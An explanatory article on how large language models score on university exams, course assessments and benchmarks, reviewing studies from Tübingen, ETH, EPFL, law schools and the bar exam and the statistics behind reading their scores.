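# Can AI Systems Pass University Course Exams? Benchmarks Built from Course Problem Sets and What Their Scores Mean

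## Course assessment, language models and benchmarks

Since the early 2020s, researchers have given large language models questions from university courses and graded the responses. A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating text a few characters at a time. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Researchers report the results as an exam mark, a pass or fail, or a percentage on a fixed set of questions.

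Universities have as much reason as AI developers to measure how well AI does on course problems. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2026) concluded in August that AI can produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and code. Credible responses can still be wrong, and measuring how often they are correct requires a test.

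### What a course assesses

Instructors usually weight several kinds of work to calculate a course grade. In the University of Illinois' *PHYS 101* (2026), an introductory course in mechanics and heat, six 50-minute tests count for 36% of the grade and a cumulative final exam for 14%. Laboratory work, which students do in groups with real measuring devices, counts for 20%, and weekly group problem-solving for 15%. Homework counts for only 7.5%, and students earn the remaining 7.5% by preparing for and attending lectures.

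The weights vary a good deal between courses. In *Introduction to Algorithms* (2011), an MIT class whose materials are on OpenCourseWare, seven problem sets (batches of homework questions) made up 30% of the grade. Two evening "quizzes", which most universities would call midterms, lasted two hours each and counted for 20% apiece, and the final exam counted for 30%.

Homework and exams measure somewhat different things. Illinois students see immediately whether a homework answer is right and can retry without limit. The MIT staff encouraged students to work on problem sets together, provided that each student wrote up the solution alone and could explain it aloud. A homework mark therefore reflects persistence and help from classmates as well as skill. Supervised exams come closer to measuring what one person can do unaided in a fixed time. In the University of Tübingen algorithms exam described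 in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023), students had 120 minutes and could bring one sheet of handwritten notes.

Exam markers work from a scheme that divides each question into points, and they often give partial credit. On the MIT course, students asked to "give an algorithm" had to provide a description, a worked example, an argument that the algorithm was correct and an analysis of its running time. They lost marks for overlooking special cases or being too wordy. The Tübingen markers gave credit in half-point steps. Next to one half-point, a marker wrote *Folgefehler*, the German word for an answer that is wrong only because an earlier answer was wrong.

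The pass mark is the lowest mark at which a student gets credit for the exam or the course. In Tübingen it was 20 points. Some instructors also set requirements that students must meet whatever their total mark. In a physics department syllabus from Northern Michigan University, the laboratory counts for 20% of the grade, and a student who fails it fails the course.

Much of this can't be attempted by a program that only reads and writes. In the Illinois course, the tests, final exam and homework make up 57.5% of the grade, and most of the rest requires a person in the room. The balance between types of assessment is shifting, partly because of AI. The MIT committee found that many instructors already give exams more weight or have students write and code in class. It warned that this weakens the incentive to work through long problem sets, and recommended oral exams, semester portfolios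 and take-home work followed by a conversation in class.

### How a language model sits an exam

The tester gives the model a prompt containing the question and usually some instructions, and the model generates a response. Diagrams complicate prompting. Bordt and von Luxburg could include the figures in their exam as text because the figures existed as typesetting code. Many newer models accept images directly, but they may not handle them as well as text. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 449 homework and exam questions from university science, mathematics and engineering courses, and 144 of the questions depend on a picture. The model with the best overall result, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 64.9% of the text-only questions correctly and 48.6% of those with pictures. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap may not come from the pictures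 alone.

The tester also decides which aids to allow. A physics student may be allowed a calculator, and a model may be allowed to run code, search the web or consult course notes. A model that can run code doesn't have to do its own arithmetic, so scores with and without tools come from different tests, even when the questions are identical.

Testers also choose how many worked examples to give the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the terms researchers still use. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the question or an instruction. In one-shot prompting, the tester places one solved example before the question, and in few-shot prompting several, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. The examples do not change the model itself and have no effect after the conversation ends.

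Solved examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot, or sometimes zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people. Few-shot is arguably fairer for a university exam, since a student who has done the problem sets has seen many solved examples. The choice matters less for strong recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that adding eight solved examples generally left accuracy at or below the zero-shot level, and that the examples mainly showed the models what format the answer should have.

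Most leading models are now reasoning models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, explains that developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to get these models to generate a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. Testers can limit the length of this chain. Gao and colleagues capped it at 16,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

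The gain from extended thinking varies widely between models. Gao and colleagues tested several model families, each in a version with extended thinking and a version without. On the 305 text-only questions, Kimi K2 scored 19.0% without thinking and 39.0% with it. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek V3.2 (41.6% and 43.3%) and Qwen3-235B (32.5% and 32.8%). These comparisons probably understate the effect of thinking, because the prompt told every model to work step by step, including those without extended thinking. The two versions of a model may also differ in other parts of their training.

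### Benchmarks, items and accuracy

CFE-Bench, the collection that Gao and colleagues built, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a fixed marking method that researchers use to compare AI systems. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 283 benchmarks, on subjects ranging from grammar to law, and criticised the field for relying too heavily on accuracy.

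An item is one question in a test, or one part of a question that earns its own mark. Each item comes with a reference solution, the instructor's or annotator's answer against which a person or program marks the response. In one CFE-Bench item, a heavy block slides towards a light puck at rest, with a wall a distance $L$ beyond the puck. All collisions are elastic, and the question is how close the block gets to the wall. The reference answer is $L\sqrt{m/M}$, where $m$ is the mass of the puck and $M$ that of the block. Marking takes some care, partly because an equivalent response such as $L/\sqrt{M/m}$ is also correct.

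Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, so it depends on what counts as an item. Gao and colleagues report variable accuracy, which gives credit for each correct quantity, and question accuracy, which requires every part of a question to be right. If a question asks for three quantities and the model finds two, it gets two thirds of the credit under variable accuracy and none under question accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.0% on variable accuracy and 59.7% on question accuracy, which works out to 268 of 449 questions.

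Gao and colleagues excluded multiple-choice and yes/no questions from CFE-Bench, along with questions that need a physical experiment or lack an objectively checkable answer. These rules are sensible for comparing models, but they mean that a percentage on CFE-Bench is not a mark in any course, even though its questions come from real courses.

### From exam paper to score

Question 1(c) of the Tübingen exam, worth one point, illustrates the whole process on a small scale. It asks for a proof that $\sqrt{n} \in o(n^{2/3})$, which means that $\sqrt{n}$ grows strictly more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, so $\sqrt{n}/n^{2/3}$ approaches zero as $n$ increases.

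Bordt and von Luxburg told ChatGPT, in February 2023, that the questions came from a computer science exam about algorithms, and asked for short, precise answers. They gave no solved examples and no hints about method, so this was zero-shot prompting. Then they pasted in the questions. For 1(c) the response set up the ratio and simplified it:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n^{1/2}}{n^{2/3}} = \lim_{n\to\infty} n^{-1/6} = 0$$

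The exponent is right, since 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, and a negative power of $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The researchers copied the response by hand onto an exam sheet and put it among the students' papers for the teaching assistants to mark. The assistants found no errors in this proof. The model earned only 2 of the 4 points on Question 1, because it ticked the wrong box in part (b) and made mistakes in a table comparing how fast functions grow. Its total for all ten questions was 20.5 points, half a point above the pass mark.

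Bordt and von Luxburg report ChatGPT's result as 20.5 out of 40, or 51%. But the exam counted only each student's best nine of ten questions, at 4 points each, so the maximum was 36. ChatGPT lost nothing by this rule because it scored zero on question 4, and 20.5 out of 36 is 57%. The same answers would score 10% on question accuracy if each of the ten numbered questions counted only when it earned full points, because the model did so only on question 9. The proof in 1(c) could not be included in CFE-Bench because the question already states the result, so there is no final value to compare and only the argument earns the point.

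### What a mark says about whoever earned it

Instructors treat an exam mark as evidence of how well a student understands the rest of the subject, which matters more to them than the ten questions on the paper. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people. People could in principle misunderstand a concept in endless ways, but in practice they do so in a few predictable ones. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. Exam authors rely on this predictability, mostly without saying so.

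A language model may not make the same few kinds of mistakes that students make. It could then answer the questions that would catch a confused student and still fail on the related material those questions are meant to represent. Bordt and von Luxburg wrote that passing their exam did not imply that ChatGPT understood computer science as one would expect of a person who had passed it, especially since solved exercises much like theirs are widely available online.

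Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular human population, and a score may not mean the same thing outside it. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their main worked example is a personality questionnaire, where the argument is strongest. A physics problem is different in one respect, since $L\sqrt{m/M}$ is the right answer whoever writes it down. But a right answer from a model does not automatically show the general ability that an instructor would credit to a student.

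Mancoridis and colleagues still accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) similarly treats its scores as a record of observed performance, not of underlying competence. Any claim about a model beyond its performance on similar questions needs its own justification, whereas for students, long experience of teaching people already provides one.

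How far such a justification can go depends on what passing means when a model sits one exam or does only the written part of a course. It also depends on who chose the questions and who or what graded the responses. The model may have got an answer another way, through the prompt, repeated attempts or its training data. If new questions are the remedy, it matters how different a question must be to count as new. It also matters what a model would have to do, beyond scoring well, to show that it understands the subject.

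## Sitting a single exam and being marked like a student

In the strictest sense, a model passes an exam if it answers the whole paper under stated conditions, the course's usual markers grade the response, and the total reaches the pass mark for students. The exam becomes easier if testers drop the questions with diagrams, and it is no longer the same exam if they allow ten attempts. Markers who know that a response came from a machine may also grade it more harshly or more generously than a student's. Bordt and von Luxburg complained in 2023 that most tests of ChatGPT on university exams used only the questions that suited it, and that the marking was often not blind.

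### The Tübingen algorithms exam

Their own experiment comes close to meeting all of these conditions. About 200 students sat the exam, which was for a second-year course in Tübingen's computer science degree. The researchers thought of entering ChatGPT only after they had written the paper, so they could not have tailored the questions to it. They put the questions to the model in 19 separate conversations. Where a question required a drawing, ChatGPT replied with drawing code, and the researchers copied the resulting picture onto the exam sheet.

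Ten teaching assistants marked the papers together on one day, each taking one exercise on every paper. They did not know that one paper came from ChatGPT, and an experimenter in the room saw no sign that anyone noticed. Some students also gave strange answers, as ChatGPT did.

ChatGPT scored 20.5 points, and the pass mark was 20. One assistant overlooked a partial mistake in exercise 3 when marking. With correct marking, ChatGPT would have scored exactly 20, which is still a pass.

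ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses differed from the students'. The students tended to struggle with dynamic programming, a method of solving a problem by building up from smaller versions of it, but ChatGPT got full marks on it. ChatGPT did badly on exercises that required the steps of a standard algorithm, which were among the easiest for the students. One answer should have been a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no path leads back to its starting point, but ChatGPT drew a network with many loops.

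Bordt and von Luxburg then repeated the test with the newer GPT-4, which scored 24 points, compared with 23.9 for the average student. The markers used the same scheme but knew the answers were GPT-4's, so the researchers treat 24 as an estimate of the score under blind marking. GPT-4's largest gain over the older model was 1.5 points on exercise 7, where it found the shortest paths through a network. On exercise 6 it scored zero, one point less than the older model.

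### Professors marking their own exams

Other early tests were less formal. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, published in April 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described giving GPT-4 the 2019 final from his course at the University of Texas at Austin. As far as he knew, nobody had ever posted the exam online. His head teaching assistant, Justin Yirka, graded the answers as he would a student's, though not blind. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, which Aaronson considered equivalent to a B, while the students had averaged 74.4.

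The first published score was 73. Yirka had given GPT-4 full marks for calculating a density matrix, a table of numbers that describes the state of a quantum system. The diagonal entries of such a matrix must add up to 1, but GPT-4's added up to 4/3. Readers of the blog spotted the mistake, and Aaronson cut the mark for that part from 5 to 1. GPT-4 also got marks for some lucky answers. On one true/false question it ticked the right answer but justified it with an unrelated theorem. Only the tick counted, as it would have for a student.

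The score was much lower in economics. For *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), Steven Landsburg took nine questions, each worth 10 points, from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. An earlier version of ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4. In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally and cares about society's resources should buy the apple. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more, while a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, so at equal prices the apple is cheaper to make. GPT-4 recommended the pear because competitive markets are efficient.

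Landsburg marked strictly. He gave GPT-4 no credit for correctly calculating an amusement park's profit, because students should know how to do that before they start the course. He also made mistakes on a question about a grocery monopoly. He left out a sentence that his students had seen, and readers found an arithmetic error in his solution. He kept the mark at zero because GPT-4's answer had missed the economics altogether.

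In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Bryan Caplan, another economics professor, reports a very different result for the same model. He had earlier given ChatGPT a D on a midterm and bet publicly that no AI would earn an A on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned one within three months. On his new midterm for fall 2023, it scored 74 out of 90, where an A started at 50 and a score below 10 was a fail. Both economists marked the answers themselves, and GPT-4 earned 82% of the points from Caplan and 4% from the other.

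The style of question probably explains much of this gap. *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the obvious textbook answer to a Landsburg question is almost always wrong. The blogger gave some of the same questions to Claude 3 Opus, which was one of the leading models at the time, and it failed too.

These results are a poor guide to current models. In September 2025, Aaronson reported in *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5 had supplied a key technical step in one of his research proofs, which is a much harder task than an undergraduate final exam.

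### Old exam questions without an exam

Many studies use real exam questions but never assemble them into a complete exam. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) collected 883 questions from 57 exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. Solutions existed for 552, and the researchers tested models, all from 2024, on 200 questions drawn at random.

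The researchers left out the open questions, which require full written answers, and kept multiple-choice questions and closed questions with short answers. Each model answered every question five times with each of two prompts. On multiple choice, GPT-4o was right 56.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.5%. On the short-answer questions, GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.3%. The researchers checked half of the short-answer responses by hand.

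Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the multiple-choice questions. If a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is $p + 0.28(1-p)$. A score of 56.7% therefore corresponds to a $p$ of about 40%, and 61.5% to about 47%. Both values of $p$ are close to the short-answer results, which fits the researchers' view that lucky guesses made multiple choice look easier.

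These results don't show whether either model would have passed. Most of the multiple-choice questions required students to add a short explanation, while the models only had to choose the right option. Nobody marked a complete paper, and a pass mark set for papers with open questions can't be applied to a set of questions without them. The models' training data may also have included solutions to exams this old.

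### Newer models on new exams

A study at ETH Zurich, *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025), followed the Tübingen design more closely. The researchers entered two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, in both take-home exams of a third-year algorithms course. Each exam had four original exercises requiring proofs, and students had two weeks to hand in their solutions. The researchers did not use the course's in-person written exams.

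One member of the teaching team generated the solutions and took no part in the grading. This person asked each model three times and submitted the best response, so the scores probably overstate what a single attempt would earn. The team also removed telltale formatting, such as long runs of subheadings. Graders marked the models' solutions mixed in with 134 student submissions for the first exam and 122 for the second. Only one grader had been suspicious while marking. The rest could not tell the models' work from the students', even after the researchers explained the experiment.

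| | Pass mark | GPT-4o | Students it beat | o1-preview | Students it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exam | 50 | 46 | 18% | 62 | 36% |
| Second exam | 60 | 56 | 6% | 92 | 58% |

GPT-4o missed the pass mark by four points both times, while o1-preview passed both exams. The graders also noted proofs that asserted a step without justifying it in seven of GPT-4o's eight exercises and three of o1-preview's. They did not always deduct points for this, because the marking scheme did not require it.

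By spring 2025 the best models could outscore every student in a class on some exams. In *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, then only days old, an exam that 90 engineering students in Kaiserslautern had sat a few days earlier. The teaching staff write new problems for every exam. They marked o3's work by the same standards as the students', although the paper does not describe blinding. o3 scored above 90%, better than every student. Of the students, 58% failed and one earned an A.

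The exam has three problems, and most of the points are for analysing the situation and setting up the right equations. o3 solved the first almost without errors and lost points on the second only for minor flaws in its diagrams. It made one major mistake in the third, on the heat properties of a fluid with constant density, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that o3 solved all the problems correctly. o3 scored nearly the same in all three runs. A few months earlier, the same group had found that GPT-4o averaged 55% on textbook problems easier than the exam.

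In spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland had o3 take eight of their law finals and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. GPT-4-turbo's grades had ranged from B+ to D three semesters earlier. The professors could explain two of o3's weaker grades. Its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled a central case in administrative law, and the professors had forgotten to give it part of the instructions for the secured transactions exam.

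The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting. It earned two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no clear improvement over o3 and thought GPT-5.5 might have done worse, but acknowledged that the difference could be noise in a small sample. Grades also stop at A+, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

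Law professors disagree about grades even when they mark only people's work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on marking legal answers, describes an experiment in which 17 professors at US law schools each marked the same set of essays without a marking guide. The intraclass correlation between one professor's marks and those of the rest was 0.58. This measure is 1 when markers agree perfectly and close to 0 when their grades are unrelated. In Germany, markers have given the same law exam grades several points apart on an 18-point scale. The difference between an A- and a B+ on one exam may therefore depend more on who marked it than on how well the model answered.

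### Choosing the comparison group

A pass mark and a ranking can give different impressions of the same performance. At ETH, o1-preview passed the first exam comfortably but did worse than most of the class. In the thermodynamics exam, a score just high enough to pass would have beaten more than half of the students.

The best-known dispute over such a ranking concerns the bar exam, which is a licensing exam for lawyers, not a university course exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half essays and other written tasks. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had not documented how it arrived at the ranking. The closest match was an unofficial chart based on an Illinois exam from February 2019. Most people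 who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 and compared it with other groups:

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 to 48 | 69 | 15 |

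The bottom two rows are estimates, because the examiners do not publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and used official figures to set the average for first-time candidates at 287.6. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, came from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average, and $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve where the share below it equals the exam's failure rate. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the average, which is the 62nd percentile only if $\sigma$ is about 34.

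On the same curve, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out gives GPT-4's percentile among those who passed:

$$\frac{0.620 - 0.303}{1 - 0.303} \approx 0.455$$

The paper gives this percentile as 48 in the abstract and 45 in the results, and the calculation supports the lower figure.

The score of 298 is open to question. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, but found that the original testers had marked the essays without the official scoring guides, without training as bar examiners and, at first, without blinding. If the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on the written part. The prompt also affected the multiple-choice score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when simply told to answer them, and 79.5% when given a detailed prompt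 and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

None of this puts the pass in much doubt. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to reverse the result. He also notes that candidates have little reason to aim much higher than a pass, so a high percentile on this exam is less informative than one on a competitive admissions test.

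Different people take the same exam each year. The average score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026), so the same score probably ranks slightly higher now.

Aaronson warned that many struggling students had dropped his course before the final, which raised the average that GPT-4 had to match. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a more extreme case in an economics course at Brown University. Students took a closed-book midterm unsupervised, with an eleven-hour window for an exam designed to take two hours. The professor then announced an in-person final and said that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades roughly matched. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final, leaving 59 who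 took it. The professor voided the midterm and lowered the pass mark to 40.

Students leave courses for many reasons, so the departures do not show who had used AI. But neither exam gives a clean human baseline. Some students may have used a chatbot on the midterm, and the final has no marks for the 27 students who left. The ETH exams have a similar problem, since students worked at home for two weeks and could have used AI. Ding and colleagues argue that this makes o1-preview's results more impressive, because some of the students it outscored may have had help from a model.

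### What one exam of 40 points can establish

The Tübingen result is a fact about ten questions. If the lecturers had written ten others on the same syllabus, ChatGPT would have scored something else, and its marks give a rough idea of how different the total could have been. It scored 2, 3, 3, 0, 2.5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 1, an average of 2.05 per exercise with a standard deviation of about 1.26. If the exercises were a random draw from all those the lecturers might have set, the standard error of the total, its typical variation from one paper to another, would be

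$$\sqrt{10} \times 1.26 \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

For a sample of ten, a 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors on each side of the mean, or from roughly 11.5 to 29.5 points. The pass mark of 20 is almost in the middle of that range. On this evidence, ChatGPT's chance of passing another paper of the same kind was not much better than even.

Lecturers spread questions across the syllabus rather than picking them at random, so real exam papers probably vary less than this calculation suggests. But even with half the standard error, the interval would run from 16 to 25 points and still include many failing marks.

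The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is also uncertain. GPT-4 gained points on six exercises, lost points on two and scored the same on the other two, for a net gain of 3.5 points. Comparing the models exercise by exercise removes the differences in difficulty between questions, but the standard error of the gain is still about 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The marking was also unblinded, which adds further doubt. Most of the evidence that GPT-4 was the better model comes from many other tests.

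Giving a model the same exam several times, as the Kaiserslautern group did with o3, shows how much its answers vary from run to run. It doesn't show how the model would do on other questions, which usually matters more for a short exam. Halving the standard error of a percentage score takes about four times as many questions. For the Tübingen exam, that would mean 40 exercises and about eight hours of a student's time.

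A single exam is much more informative when the result is far from the pass mark. No plausible marking error would turn GPT-4's 4 out of 90 on Landsburg's questions into a pass, or o3's score of over 90% in thermodynamics into a fail. But the thermodynamics exam had only three problems, which left much of the course untested, and o3 made a major mistake on only one topic, which was fairly specialised.

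## Passing a whole course or a degree

A student who does badly on one exam can often still pass the course, because homework, projects and other exams also count. A model can benefit in the same way, but it may fail if there is one compulsory component it can't attempt.

### A weighted total with conditions

Instructors usually calculate a course mark by multiplying the mark for each component by its weight and adding up the results. If the weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ sum to 1 and the marks are $m_1, \dots, m_k$, the total is

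$$M = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

A student passes if $M$ reaches the pass mark and every compulsory component reaches its own minimum.

Suppose that problem sets count for 30% of a course, a midterm for 20%, a final exam for 40% and a laboratory for 10%. A model scores 90 on the problem sets, 80 on the midterm and 75 on the final. It gets 0 for the laboratory because it can't attend. Its total is

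$$0.3 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 73$$

With a pass mark of 60, the model passes comfortably. If the laboratory is compulsory, as in the Northern Michigan physics course, the model would fail even with full marks on everything else.

Researchers who can't test a model on laboratory work sometimes leave it out and rescale the other weights. That would give this model 73/0.9, or about 81, for the same answers. The choice matters more when the missing component is larger. If the missing part is scored as zero, a model that averages 81 on the rest of a course falls below 60 overall once that part exceeds about 26% of the mark.

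### Fifty courses at EPFL

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many courses GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 could pass at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Teaching staff volunteered past exams, assignments and exercises from 50 courses in nine Bachelor's, Master's and online programmes. For the campus programmes, the sample covered roughly a third to two thirds of the required courses.

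The researchers discarded about 57% of the material they collected, removing duplicates, questions without a solution, and questions that depended on a diagram, image or plot. They acknowledge that leaving out the questions with diagrams probably raised the scores. Of the remaining 5,579 questions, 3,460 were multiple-choice and 2,119 were open. About 70% were in English and the rest were in French.

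Each model answered the questions under eight prompting strategies:

- Three strategies asked directly for an answer. One was zero-shot, one included the most similar question in the collection as a solved example, and one had the model name three experts in the field and answer as each of them.
- Three asked for reasoning first. One simply told the model to work step by step, one added four solved examples, and one had the model simulate a discussion between three experts.
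- Two asked the model to check itself, either by criticising an earlier answer or by following a fixed sequence from understanding the question to confirming the result.

A program marked the multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 marked the open answers by comparing them with the reference solutions and giving each a score of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0. To check GPT-4's marking, 28 members of teaching staff from 11 courses marked 3,732 of the answers, spending about five minutes on each, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them.

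Staff and GPT-4 gave average marks that differed by only 2.75 percentage points, but they gave the same rating to fewer than half of the answers. Within a single course, their averages typically differed by 8.5 points, and in one course by 26. Errors of that size largely cancel out across 11 courses, but they could easily change a particular course from a fail to a pass.

GPT-4 averaged 55.9% with the plain zero-shot prompt and 65.1% when told to reason step by step. A majority vote across the eight strategies gave GPT-4 65.8%, hardly better than the step-by-step prompt alone, and gave GPT-3.5 52.2%.

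On multiple-choice questions, a majority vote means choosing the option that the model picked most often, which any student using the model could do. On open questions, Borges and colleagues took the most common grade among the model's eight answers, so a question with two correct, two almost correct and four mostly incorrect answers counted as mostly incorrect. A student could not do this, because they would have eight different answers and no grades. The result is best read as an estimate of how good a typical answer was.

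The researchers also report that at least one of GPT-4's eight answers was correct for 85.1% of questions. To get that score, a student would have to recognise the right answer every time. On multiple-choice questions, the figure can be high even for a model that knows very little. Someone who guessed at random eight times on a question with four options would hit the right one at least once with probability

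$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

The EPFL results show a similar effect. On 229 multiple-choice questions from one computer science course, GPT-3.5 scored 52.0% by majority vote and GPT-4 scored 66.8%. But at least one of GPT-3.5's answers was right on 88.2% of the questions, compared with 85.2% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 probably did better on this second measure because its answers varied more. Borges and colleagues argue that a student who couldn't produce an answer might still recognise it, which is reasonable for some questions. The student would have to supply the 19 points between 65.8% and 85.1% from their own knowledge.

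To estimate course passes, the researchers used the majority-vote scores and treated the two question types separately. Only 35 of the 50 courses had multiple-choice questions and 42 had open ones. Counting from the scores for each course, GPT-4 would have passed:

| Pass mark | On multiple-choice questions (35 courses) | On open questions (42 courses) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 32 |
| 60% | 24 | 25 |
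| 70% | 14 | 15 |

These counts are within one course of the researchers' reported percentages, which are 89%, 68% and 38% for multiple choice and 77% for open questions at the 50% mark. At that mark, GPT-3.5 passed 70% of courses on multiple choice and 50% on open questions.

Raising the pass mark from 50% to 70% cuts the number of passes by more than half, which is a larger effect than switching between the two question types. Some passes are also based on very few questions. Eight of the 42 courses had three or fewer open questions, and GPT-4 "passed" one online life sciences course by answering a single question correctly.

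GPT-4 did worst in courses with a lot of mathematical derivation. In one required mathematics course, it scored 35.6% on 118 multiple-choice questions and 47.2% on 103 open ones. It did well on questions about code and text, and averaged 69.9% in the university's largest classes. In Bachelor's courses, its accuracy was 38 points lower on questions instructors rated "very hard" than on those rated "very easy".

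All of these are pass rates on collections of questions. The researchers left out laboratories and projects and did not apply the courses' grading weights. Some EPFL courses deduct marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, but the study gave those answers zero. If exams count for 90% of a course's grade but most of its questions in the collection came from homework, applying the weights could change the result a lot.

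### Complete courses, with labs and projects

When early studies put ChatGPT through a course, it often failed the components that EPFL left out. According to the literature review in *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023), ChatGPT narrowly passed an introductory physics course and earned a B- in functional programming, but could not pass introductory computer engineering because that course included figures and hands-on labs. The study of the computer engineering course, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course* (2023), concluded that a system able to read and draw diagrams would have a much better chance. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT also did badly on text-based tasks, scoring 20 out of 100 on work from a third-year solid mechanics course and 27 out of 100 on an exam about water distribution.

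Programming courses suit a language model much better, because even the labs consist of writing code. *Benchmarking of LLM Based Generative AI for CSE Undergraduate Curriculum* (Goodman, Bhunia and Jamieson, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 on two courses at Miami University in Ohio. The researchers uploaded each assignment with the instruction "Solve the attached assignment", and the course instructor marked the answers, knowing they came from ChatGPT.

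| | First programming course: weight | ChatGPT-4 | Data structures course: weight | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam | 20% | 86% | 25% | 90% |
| Midterms | 30% | 91% and 88% | 25% | 90% |
| Labs | 15% | 84.9% | 15% | 97.2% |
| Quizzes | 10% | 85.7% | 15% | 92.1% |
| Projects | 20% | 91% | 15% | 98.4% |
| Participation and career assignments | 5% | 100% (assumed) | 5% | 100% (assumed) |
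| Course mark | | 88.56% (B+) | | 93% (A-) |

The instructors had expected 100% on everything. ChatGPT lost marks in the first course partly because the assignments showed the required output as an image in a PDF, and ChatGPT made up wording that did not match. It did better in the more advanced course.

Goodman and colleagues gave ChatGPT the full 5% for participation, assuming that a student who took part would get it. Without those marks, its totals for the two courses fall to 83.6% and 88.2%. Both are still clear passes, but the second is slightly below the first course's original total, which earned a B+.

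A more demanding case is AE 353, a third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois. Control theory deals with keeping a system such as an aircraft stable by continually adjusting its inputs. To imitate a student who makes as little effort as possible, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (*The Lazy Student's Dream*, 2025) gave the free version of ChatGPT about 115 pieces of coursework from fall 2024, including 92 homework questions, two midterms, three programming projects and a final exam.

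They tried screenshots of the questions, questions retyped in simple notation, and questions preceded by the relevant lecture notes. The notes worked best, and the overall result uses them:

| | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
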